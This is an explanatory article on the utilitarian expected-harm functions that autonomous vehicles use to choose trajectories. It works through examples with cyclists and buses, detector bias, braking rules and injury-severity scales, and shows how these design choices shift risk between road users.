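# Harm-minimising autonomous vehicles: how utilitarian utility functions work and how their design biases outcomes between road users

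## What it means to program a vehicle to minimise harm

A harm-minimising autonomous vehicle is a self-driving vehicle whose software scores each manoeuvre by the injury it is likely to cause to everyone nearby, then carries out the one with the best score. Planning software commonly compares possible paths by a number already, and a utilitarian design adds a view, drawn from moral philosophy, about what that number should measure. Its designers have to decide how likely each collision is, how bad each injury would be, how much each person's injuries count, how to combine them, and how much delay to accept to avoid them. Any of these decisions can leave a pedestrian, a cyclist, a passenger or another driver in more danger than an alternative would.

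### Passing a cyclist

Suppose the vehicle comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches from the other direction. Many times a second, the software chooses a trajectory, which is a planned path and the speeds along it for the next few seconds. If the vehicle stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist, the cyclist bears most of the risk. If it moves slightly over the centre line, the cyclist gets more room but the occupants pass closer to the lorry. Braking and waiting behind the cyclist takes longer and exposes the occupants and whoever is driving behind them to the risk of a rear-end collision.

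The transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, uses crossing the line to give a cyclist room as an example of an ethical decision that drivers make without noticing. It is ethical because any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics. Human drivers make this transfer by feel and differently each time, whereas software makes it the same way in every vehicle that runs it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) notes that once an imbalance in crash risk is coded into lane position and passing distance, it produces a matching increase in real crashes. Passing a cyclist ten centimetres too close hardly matters once, but repeated over a fleet's yearly mileage it could injure cyclists.

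*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) warns that planners that weigh only the automated vehicle's own safety against its progress could disregard everyone else's safety. For example, cutting in front of a slower car may be objectively safe for the automated vehicle, while the slower car's passengers perceive significant risk. The paper defines driving ethics as considering the costs and benefits for all road users. Utilitarianism is one theory of how to do that.

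### Three claims, and what engineers keep of them

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave utilitarianism its classic form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks that form into eleven claims, three of which matter most for a vehicle.

- Only outcomes count. Who had right of way matters only through its effects, for instance because other drivers expect the vehicle to respect it.
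- Everyone counts equally. A broken leg is as bad for the cyclist as for the passenger.
- The sum decides. The right manoeuvre is the one with the best total over everybody affected.

The sum includes how severe each harm is, so three people's bruises do not outweigh one person's death just because more people are hurt. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that most people already accept adding up harms across people on the roads. Extremely low speed limits would save lives, but most people judge that the inconvenience to many drivers would outweigh that benefit.

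Most pairs of the claims are logically independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a person can accept some and reject others. A planner can likewise be utilitarian in one part and something else in another. If a programmer gives the occupants extra weight, the planner loses equal consideration but keeps the other two claims. Equal consideration remains if the programmer instead replaces the sum with the largest risk to any one person.

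No vehicle could calculate everything that classical utilitarians wanted to count, which was all pleasure and pain, for everyone, for as long as the effects of an act last. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, an early article on building moral decision-making into computers, observe that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, which appears to put some key ethical principles beyond effective computation. Engineers therefore usually count only physical injuries to people close enough to be hit, over the next few seconds. This leaves out the grief of a victim's family, the fright of a cyclist whom the car narrowly misses, and slower effects, such as parents forbidding their children to cycle on a road where cars pass close. Omitted harms have no weight in the vehicle's decisions, and in these examples they fall more heavily on people outside the vehicle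 than on those inside it.

### The utility function and expected value

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome or manoeuvre a number, so that software can pick the best. Engineers call it a cost function when lower is better, as with harm. The vehicle cannot know which outcome will follow from a trajectory, so the number has to be an expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. The textbook gives an example with lives saved:

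- a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 lives;
- a 50% chance of saving 150 lives is worth 0.50 × 150 = 75 lives.

By this calculation, the option less likely to succeed is the better choice. The same calculation with injuries instead of lives saved gives expected harm. A road user's risk from a manoeuvre is the expected harm to that person.

The table gives the expected harm over a million passes in the cyclist example, using figures invented for illustration. Severity runs from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (dead). The vehicle carries one occupant, and the risk to the lorry driver is small enough to ignore.

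| Trajectory | Cyclist | Occupant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the lane | 30 collisions × 0.5 = 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Cross the line | 4 collisions × 0.5 = 2 | 10 collisions × 0.8 = 8 | 10 |

The software would cross the line. The total falls by a third, and the occupant's risk rises from nothing to 8. Now put a second person in the vehicle, equally exposed. Crossing the line scores 2 + 16 = 18, holding the lane still scores 15, and the vehicle passes close. The cyclist's safety has come to depend on how many people are sitting in the car, although nobody wrote a line of code about that. (Waiting behind the cyclist might beat both on injury alone, which is one reason practical functions also put a price on time.)

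A harm-minimising vehicle uses utilitarianism as a decision procedure, calculating the expected consequences of each trajectory. *Types of Utilitarianism* distinguishes a decision procedure, which people use when thinking about what to do, from a criterion of rightness, which settles what makes an act right. Utilitarians almost universally advise against calculating expected consequences in daily life, because people make mistakes and may never finish, and they recommend rules of thumb instead. Fast processors let the vehicle finish the calculation, but its total can still be wrong if the probabilities and severities that go into it are wrong.

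### Top-down and bottom-up

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who write on machine ethics, helped popularise a distinction between top-down and bottom-up ways of building moral behaviour into a machine. In a top-down approach, someone chooses an ethical theory and writes it into the software, which uses it to rank the options. In a bottom-up approach, the software learns from examples, ratings or feedback.

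Top-down designs need not be utilitarian, because a programmer can also write rules. Goodall discusses a proposal that gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. A car following that order might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision with another car, even if braking would make the collision much milder. An expected-harm function would count the harm in the other 99% of cases. It also always returns an action, whereas a car whose rules conflict may stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road.

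Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) give inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a pattern of preferences by observing how people behave, as an example of bottom-up design. An early precedent is ALVINN, a vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon University that used a neural network to learn steering from two minutes of observing a human driver. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, thinks a similar technique could work for moral choices, but sees two problems. First, people do not always behave as they think they should, and a driver may shove a neighbouring car into oncoming traffic to save himself. Second, neural networks are hard to inspect, so a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own customers in one, and only long-term crash statistics would reveal it.

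In a top-down function, the same preference is a visible weight that an inspector can find and a regulator can dispute. This is an advantage, though reading a weight is easier than predicting its effect in traffic. Goodall recommends a mixture of approaches, as Wallach and Allen had. Developers would start with an explicit system that minimises overall damage under open standards. They would later add a learned component for cases the rules do not settle, and finally a way for the system to explain its choices in ordinary language.

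### From Jeremy to the road

The first utilitarian programs were written for uses other than driving. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2005) collected papers from a symposium on machine ethics, including one on a utilitarian mobile robot called Utilibot and one on a program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, Jeremy multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability. It then added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total.

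*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a version of the program Jeremy with simpler inputs. The user rates each person's pleasure on a five-step scale from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. A mild displeasure that is very likely scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. A severe one that is not very likely scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, so Jeremy ranks it higher. This may be adequate for planning an evening out, but it would be unusable for driving, because the scale cannot rate a death as more than twice as bad as an annoyance or represent a one-in-a-million chance.

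The program's developers thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person, since it can do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every option. They still switched to a theory with several competing duties, because a theory that only adds up benefits and harms can justify killing one person to save others.

Goodall's two 2014 papers brought the idea to road vehicles. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, he reported finding no published research on how highly automated vehicles should crash when they cannot avoid it. He proposed a simple function that adds up severity times probability for each trajectory, and considered the probabilities the most technically complex part and the severities the most morally difficult. He also stressed that a human driver can decide how to crash in the moment, while an automated vehicle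 follows logic that somebody wrote months or years earlier.

Public debate has mostly started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the vehicle version, a car must either hit a child or swerve and kill its own passenger. Goodall considers such cases useful as stress tests for an ethical strategy, but real driving rarely offers two options with certain results. In his example, a vehicle calculates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance of someone in the road, compared with a 2% chance of a car alongside. Whether the vehicle should change lanes then depends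 on how bad each collision would be, and for whom.

### Unequal burdens and biased outcomes

Some road users are more likely than others to be hurt or killed in a crash, however the vehicles are programmed. Cyclists, pedestrians and others without a vehicle body around them are known as vulnerable road users, and when a car hits them they usually come off far worse than anyone inside it. Risk also varies with sex and age. Goodall quotes the safety researcher Leonard Evans as saying that, in a crash between two drivers, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old.

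A biased outcome is a lasting difference in risk between groups of road users that comes from the design of the utility function and lacks a good justification. This excludes a single close pass that happens by chance, and differences in risk that come only from the physical vulnerability of the human body.

Risk depends on how often impacts happen and how badly they hurt, and the software greatly influences both how often they happen and at what speed. A planner that leaves a cyclist the same gap as a van treats the two alike, but it leaves the cyclist with more expected harm than a wider gap would. The cyclist's risk therefore comes partly from the design and partly from being easier to injure.

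Changing the utility function and measuring whose risk changes can show how much of the burden depends on software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares ethical, selfish and standard versions of the Munich planner, an open-source planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp at the Technical University of Munich. The comparison uses the 100 highest risks that arose for each group of road users. Switching from the selfish to the ethical version shifted risk from vulnerable road users to the vehicle, and the vulnerable users' risk fell by more than the vehicle's rose. These modelled risks did not fully match the harm in the accidents that occurred, which the paper attributes partly to inaccuracies in the model and partly to the small number of accidents. Still, the result suggests that software can shift a good deal of the burden.

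The hardest part of defining harm minimisation is justifying it. Goodall describes a Google patent in which a vehicle in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves away from the truck and towards the car, presumably because hitting the car would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, without either group having been consulted. This seems unfair to Goodall, although he thinks the public might accept it if the manufacturer explained its method openly and gave a coherent reason.

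He borrows tests from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who asks whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had a say, and whether the decision-maker gains from other people's exposure. The driver of the small car gets nothing from the shift and had no say in it, while the people in the automated vehicle are safer. A utilitarian designer can reply that the lower total harm justifies the shift. But if that were always enough, no function that really minimised total harm could be biased, however it distributed that harm. A critic who calls such a function biased needs a standard of fairness other than total harm.

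## Calculating the expected harm of each manoeuvre

Goodall writes his severity-times-probability function for a trajectory X as

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X)

where x stands for each possible outcome, s(x) is the severity function and P(x | X) is the probability of x if the vehicle takes that trajectory. The Σ adds up the products over all the outcomes. The probability is conditional on the trajectory because the vehicle's own movements change what is likely to happen. Goodall calls this a primitive form. He also wants the software to judge how far it can trust each estimate, given the quality of the sensor data, and the formula has no term for that.

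### The bus on the bridge

In Goodall's example, an automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can go off the bridge (A), hit the bus head-on (B) or try to squeeze past on the right (C). C avoids a crash if the bus returns to its own lane, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If the bus does not return, the two vehicles collide with only part of their fronts overlapping, which is more likely to injure people than a full frontal collision.

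Goodall gives no figures for these outcomes, so the ones used here are invented. Harm runs from 0 to 1, the vehicle carries one occupant, and the bus has a 10% chance of correcting its course. Going off the bridge causes a harm of 0.9 to the occupant. A head-on crash causes 0.4 to the occupant and 0.1 to the bus driver, and a failed attempt to squeeze past causes 0.7 to the occupant and 0.1 to the driver.

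| Trajectory | Only a driver on the bus | Driver and 20 passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Off the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B. Head-on | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| C. Squeeze past | 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.72 | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.26 |

With only a driver on the bus, B has the lowest total, but that result depends heavily on the estimated 10% chance of the bus correcting. If that chance is q, C scores 0.8 × (1 − q), which drops below 0.5 once q exceeds 37.5%. The software therefore directs the vehicle into the front of the bus at an estimate of 35%, but towards the gap at 40%. At 40%, the occupant's own risk is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.4 of a head-on crash. The software still picks C because the bus driver's risk falls from 0.1 to 0.06.

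The last column adds 20 passengers, each of whom would suffer a harm of 0.03 (perhaps a few bruises) in any collision with the vehicle. Together, these small harms make A the best choice, which raises the occupant's risk from 0.4 to 0.9. The choice switches to A at the fourteenth passenger, who raises B's expected harm from 0.89 to 0.92.

A car may well be unable to count the fourteen people on an oncoming bus. Hölzer (2025), a doctoral researcher in Hamburg who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, notes in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot always determine how many people are involved. If the software counts only the driver, it chooses B, even though B's true total is 1.1 and the alternative's is 0.9. It could assume an average load instead, but with an average of ten passengers B scores 0.8, so the vehicle would stay on the bridge whether the bus was full or empty.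 *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* suggests that connected vehicles could one day share how many people they carry. The occupant's life would then depend on a message from another vehicle, which somebody could falsify.

### The planning loop

A working planner makes the same kind of comparison as in the bridge example many times a second, mostly when there is no emergency. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the Munich planner as repeating the following loop.

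1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories from the vehicle's current position and speed.
2. A neural network predicts where each of the other road users will go. For each moment it gives a most likely position with a two-dimensional bell curve around it (a bivariate normal distribution).
3. For each point on each trajectory, the planner calculates the probability that the vehicle and the road user will collide, given their shapes.
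4. It multiplies that probability by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1, based on such things as speed and mass. This gives every road user a risk on every trajectory.
5. It sets aside trajectories that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no others, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost combines several measures of risk with progress and comfort.
6. It carries out one time step of the chosen trajectory and starts again.

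*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* presents a five-step model that also multiplies collision probability by estimated harm, for every trajectory and every traffic participant. Neither design requires zero risk, because a planner that allowed no chance of a collision would never pull out into traffic. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Step 4 gives a separate risk for each moment of the trajectory. The planner reduces these to one number per road user by taking the maximum over time. Suppose a pedestrian has a 10% chance of being in the car's path, and the car takes ten time steps to pass her. The maximum is 10%. Adding the risks would give 100%, and treating the steps as independent would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Both methods overstate the risk because if she is in the way at one step, she is almost certainly in the way at the next, so they count the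 same 10% several times.

The maximum, by contrast, can underestimate the chance of a collision at some point, which is at least as high as the highest figure for any one moment and may be higher. A car that stays beside a wobbling cyclist for four seconds gives the cyclist more chances to swerve into it than a car that passes in one second. If the gap is the same, the maximum can be the same for both passes. It is a reasonable approximation for someone stepping into the road, but a worse one for people the vehicle drives alongside.

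The planner does assume that collisions with different road users are independent. If the vehicle has a risk of 0.1 from one car and 0.2 from another, its combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The planner uses this combined figure only for the vehicle itself, when checking the maximum acceptable risk.

### Errors in the prediction

A small error in the predicted spread of a road user's movements can produce a large error in the estimated risk. Suppose the vehicle plans to leave a cyclist a gap of 1.5 metres, and the predictor gives the cyclist's sideways position a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The cyclist would have to drift three standard deviations to close the gap, which has a probability of about 0.13%. If the real standard deviation is 0.75 metres, a drift of two standard deviations would close the gap, and the probability is about 2.3%. The planner has then underestimated the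 cyclist's risk by a factor of about 17, even though it predicted the most likely path correctly.

A random error of this sort would even out over many road users. Outcomes become biased when the predictor is regularly overconfident about one group, for instance because its training data contained few children or few cyclists on rough surfaces. The planner would then pass those people too closely every time, even though the code weights everyone equally. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* acknowledges that bias in the risk model carries through to the decisions. Its 2,000 simulated scenarios are a limited check on this, because the road users in them follow fixed courses and do not react to the vehicle.

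### People the detector misses

The Munich planner adds up the risks of the road users it has detected, and its collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where they will go next. If the detector misses a person, the planner predicts no path for them and adds nothing to the sum, so it treats the space they occupy as empty road.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of one group and 30% of another. Over many encounters, the planner counts 90% of the first group's risk and 70% of the second's. Those percentages work much like weights, although nobody chose them and the utility function doesn't include them.

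Researchers have measured such gaps on street images. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two people labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and one American dataset already had labels for skin tone. The results differed a great deal between traits:

- the proportion of children who went undetected was 20.14% higher than that of adults, on average;
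- the gap between women and men was 1.19%;
- the gap between dark and light skin was 0.44%.

Lighting also affected the detectors, which missed significantly more women than men at night. In brighter scenes they could be both more accurate and fairer, so a designer does not necessarily have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

The skin-tone figure is less reassuring than it looks because it rests on 3,513 labels, far fewer than the 20,115 for age, and averages over conditions. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues also labelled only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so their sample was easier to detect and excluded hazardous cases such as a child half hidden by a parked car.

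Khoshkdahan and colleagues then tested whether posture affects detection, running eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They used marked joint positions to sort people automatically by stance and direction. The detectors more often missed people with their legs together, people with straight elbows, and people seen from the side. The side view is the most worrying, since it is typically what the car sees when a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head. At middling settings, a hidden ankle or knee raised the miss rate by around 30 percentage points for the detector ALFNet, but by under ten for Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN also had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups.

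The study also shows that a seemingly technical setting can greatly change how many pedestrians a detector misses. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the system ignores those below a cut-off chosen by engineers. With no cut-off, Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians and ALFNet 7.2%. With a cut-off of 0.75, they missed 10.8% and 60.6%. An expected-harm calculation does not strictly need a cut-off. It could count a shape with a 40% chance of being a person at 40% of a person's risk, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude it. Without a cut-off, engineers would first have to check that the scores behave like real probabilities, and the car would slow down for more shadows and signposts.

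Hölzer traces unequal detection to three sources. Small objects are harder for sensors to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Developers may also optimise and assess a detector on overall accuracy, which can hide a gap between groups. Better data and separate scores for each group can reduce the last two problems. The first is partly a physical limit, and Hölzer wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment to accept because of it. Designers can still partly compensate for late detection of children by making the vehicle drive more slowly where children are likely to be.

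These detection studies count misses in still images, not injuries. A moving vehicle records the same person in many frames and may also have radar or laser sensors, so it will fail to detect far fewer people than the miss rates suggest. But misses in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, because a child who is hard to detect in one frame because she is small and badly lit is usually still small and badly lit in the next. Detecting her half a second late also matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in that time.

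### Is braking always the answer?

If the probabilities are this fragile, it may seem better not to calculate at all in an emergency. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, said in 2016 that the answer to these dilemmas is almost always "slam on the brakes". In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argues that a well-maintained car should always brake in a straight line if it will hit something whether or not it swerves while braking, and none of the things it might hit is a vehicle.

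Her main reason is tyre grip. A tyre grips the road better when it rolls than when it slides, and it starts to slide once the total force on it passes a limit. Braking and turning both add to that force, so a car that swerves has to brake less hard or risk a skid, and a skidding car may spin and hit something side-on. According to a study she cites, a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact. For pedestrians, the risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h.

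Rough figures show the size of the effect. If a car travelling at 50 km/h is 8 metres from a pedestrian, and its tyres allow a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking in a straight line reduces its speed at impact to about 29 km/h. If it instead uses 60% of its grip to turn, 80% is left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. After 8 metres it is still travelling at about 34 km/h and has moved just over a metre sideways, which is not enough to avoid somebody standing in the middle of its path. It might avoid somebody at the edge, but in Davnall's dilemma there is something else to hit there.

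She also doubts that the car would have enough information to justify a swerve. It cannot detect who is standing behind the people at the front of a group, and children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerve. She says that on an open road with an empty verge, the car would need to be sure of the grip, the bumps and any ditch before leaving its lane. This last requirement seems too strict, because in an expected-harm calculation a swerve only needs better odds than braking, and on a wide, dry, empty road a swerve might sometimes have them.

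Davnall limits her solution to cases with one vehicle, so it does not settle the case of the bus on the bridge. She accepts that when a truck is coming head-on, braking does relatively little to reduce the force of the crash, and that mounting a low kerb before stopping may be safer if there is room. Rear-end collisions are also a problem for her solution, because an emergency stop could be the worst choice available if a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following closely. She still thinks braking is a good enough general policy to be worth considering, given that every car of the same model will follow it.

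Hölzer reaches a similar conclusion from regulation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, allows a vehicle to evade a collision only if the manoeuvre

- is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking would be,
- does not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path, and
- does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

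He argues that an evasive manoeuvre is justified only when the vehicle can predict the result well enough, and that braking should be the default until it can. Such prediction is very difficult because the result depends on how other people react and on the ground beyond the road.

Both arguments still rely on calculating expected harm. Davnall compares the probabilities and severities of two manoeuvres and finds that one nearly always has the lower expected harm. Engineers who adopt her rule have made that comparison once, in advance, so the car does not have to make it on the road. The regulation requires the vehicle to compare the safety of evading with that of braking, so a vehicle that ever evades needs some estimate of both. The regulation can also conflict with minimising total expected harm. With 20 passengers on the bus, driving off the bridge gives the lowest total, but it is far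 less safe for the vehicle's occupant than a head-on crash, so on a natural reading the regulation's first condition forbids it.

A braking rule also distributes risk. It minimises the impact speed for people in front of the vehicle but passes some risk to those behind and to the occupants. Most people would probably think this fair, since a following driver is supposed to leave enough room to stop, but the engineer who programs the brakes is still choosing who bears the risk.

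### Do such choices arise at all?

In August 2026, Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reported that David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, considers the trolley problem a myth. On this view, a self-driving car would in theory always be able to prevent the accident. The French motoring site was sceptical, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

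Goodall had given a counterexample in 2014. A vehicle is waiting at a red light, surrounded by other cars, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The vehicle has done nothing wrong, but it cannot avoid being hit. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, one from which every possible trajectory ends in a collision. A planner can check its trajectories in advance and avoid those that lead to such states, but only by predicting what other people will do, and people sometimes act unpredictably. Twohig's claim is more plausible if it means that careful driving makes these situations rare.

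The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a subtler version of the objection. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims is probably slow enough to stop, and one moving too fast to stop probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants for the sake of argument that the dilemmas never happen, but denies that this makes them irrelevant. He points out that the ideal gas law describes real gases well in a broad range of cases, even though no real gas is ideal. A dilemma whose outcomes are certain is similarly useful because it isolates one feature of an action, so that people can judge whether that feature matters morally.

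Keeling uses one to test harm minimisation itself. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The automated vehicle can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. If avoiding harm is all that matters, the vehicle must accelerate. Keeling thinks it may brake, because doing harm differs from allowing it. Readers who share that judgement have found something that a function counting only injuries leaves out, whether or not a motorcyclist ever skids that way. (A car that always brakes would do what Keeling permits, although nobody designed it with the distinction in mind.)

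Others object that real driving involves risk, so it is a different kind of problem from dilemmas about choosing between certain deaths. Keeling replies that an expected-utility calculation needs values as well as probabilities, and that the dilemmas help settle the values. In Goodall's formula, the dilemmas inform s(x), while engineers estimate P(x | X).

This reply explains convincingly what dilemmas are for, but it does not show that they should get most of the attention. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* criticises both philosophers who discuss unavoidable collisions, because they set the probability of a collision to one and argue about its severity, and engineers, because they concentrate on reducing the probability. Any ordinary manoeuvre redistributes risk by changing both probability and severity, as Goodall argued about the room a car leaves a cyclist.

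A rule to brake when a crash is unavoidable leaves most of the expected-harm calculation in place, because it applies only once a collision is imminent, whereas the vehicle chooses its speed, lane position and following distance throughout the journey. If a pedestrian at the kerb has a 5% chance of stepping out, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h before she moves protects her far more than any manoeuvre in the last half second, but it delays the occupants slightly. The braking rule does not specify whether a 5% chance is enough to justify slowing down.

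### Systems that learn to drive end to end

The calculations so far have assumed a system with separate parts: a detector that lists the people nearby, a predictor that assigns them probabilities, and a planner that scores trajectories. In an end-to-end learned system, a single neural network, usually trained on recordings of human driving, turns camera images into a path or a steering command. Such a network need not contain any s(x) or P(x | X), so a preference inside it is hard to find, a drawback Goodall also saw in bottom-up designs.

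Keeling addresses an early form of this problem. Some philosophers had designed algorithms that take a dilemma as input and return the permitted actions. He accepts that the rise of neural networks is a decisive objection to using these algorithms in vehicles, and responds by distinguishing a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness. A network that never calculates expected harm can still cause more or less of it, and engineers can judge its driving by that standard.

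Developers could apply the standard during training by penalising simulated driving that puts people at high risk. They could also apply it on the road, where a separate planner would score the paths that a network proposes and reject the dangerous ones. The Munich planner would allow this in principle, because it does not depend on how the candidate paths are generated. However, such a planner needs its own detector and predictor, and it cannot account for a child whom its detector misses.

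Hölzer is sceptical of vehicles that keep learning from experience in traffic. Regulators would have to test them extensively against a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which he says nobody has found yet. Expected harm is a candidate because it gives regulators a number to test against, but they would still have to agree on how severe each harm is.

Learning from people also introduces a source of bias that an explicit function does not have. Human drivers show racial and gender bias in which pedestrians they stop for. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) finds that general-purpose language models, including models that also take images, can repeat this bias when they make driving decisions. The paper studies yielding rather than trolley problems partly because yielding happens much more often. It does not test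 the networks that car makers train on driving footage, so the size of any bias in those is still unknown. A tester could look for bias without inspecting the network's internals, by showing it the same crossing with different pedestrians and comparing how often it stops.

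## Putting a number on injury

An expected-harm calculation requires both a probability and a severity for every collision, but severity has no natural unit. Software can compare a broken wrist, a lifelong brain injury and a death only if they are on one scale. Engineers can choose from several scales, and their choice can change a manoeuvre's ranking from best to worst.

### Money, deaths and energy

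Repair cost is easy to obtain because insurers already calculate it, but a dented lorry can cost more than a bruised cyclist. Wider measures of crash cost share this problem to a lesser degree. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US agency that regulates lorries and buses, counts medical bills, lost productivity, congestion, property damage and lost quality of life. It puts the average large-truck crash without injuries at $49,398 in 2023 dollars. By the same method, the lost quality of life from a minor injury is about $39,600, before medical bills. A vehicle that minimised these costs might sometimes knock over a cyclist to avoid blocking a motorway. The Munich planner leaves out property damage because its developers think personal injury must clearly come first.

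A utility function that counted only deaths, which are simpler to count than injuries, would ignore a great deal of harm, most of it to people outside cars. For every person who dies on Europe's roads, about five more suffer serious injuries, often with lifelong consequences, according to the European Commission's *Serious traffic injuries*. Most of the seriously injured are vulnerable road users.

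Kinetic energy is another possible measure of injury severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an example of a more general method. The method covers each vehicle with overlapping circles and gives every pair of circles its own severity function, so that a front-to-side collision can score differently from a front-to-rear one. Kinetic energy is quick to calculate, but it describes the crash better than the injuries, because a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s carries 75 kilojoules whether it hits a pedestrian or a wall.

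### The Abbreviated Injury Scale

Researchers who want to measure injury directly mostly use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), a medical classification that runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (untreatable). A fractured breastbone is a 2, an open fracture of the upper arm a 3, and a ruptured liver with loss of tissue a 5. Because one person can have several injuries, the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS) is the person's highest AIS score. MAIS3+ means at least one injury of level 3 or higher, and EU countries use it as a common definition of a serious road injury.

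The European Commission describes the AIS as an ordinal scale, which means that it ranks injuries without showing how far apart they are in severity. Adding up the levels can therefore give absurd results. Suppose one trajectory would rupture one person's liver (level 5) and another would fracture three people's breastbones (level 2 each). The totals are 5 and 6, so software that minimises the total would choose the trajectory that ruptures the liver.

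The scale also mainly reflects the threat to life, so a foot injury that leaves a permanent limp can rank below a chest injury that heals in a few months.

### The official American weights

The US Department of Transportation publishes a weight for each injury level, expressed as a fraction of a death. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The dollar values here are the weights multiplied by that figure.

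| MAIS level | Fraction of a death | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2 Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3 Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| 4 Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5 Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6 Unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

With these weights, the ruptured liver scores 0.593 and the three fractured breastbones 3 × 0.047 = 0.141, so the choice reverses.

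The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death, not a price for any particular person. In an example from the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016*, a person would pay $1,000 to reduce her annual risk of death by one in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The department estimates the figure mostly from the extra wages that workers receive for riskier jobs. In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts instead used the victim's expected earnings, which would give a pensioner's life hardly any value.

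The fractions come from quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Researchers estimated what share of a person's remaining quality-adjusted life each type of injury takes away. Because the measure is a share, a serious injury counts as 10.5% of a death at any age. A function that counted life-years instead would value one person with 60 years left as much as six people with ten years left. The department rules this out for its own analyses by using a single value regardless of age or income.

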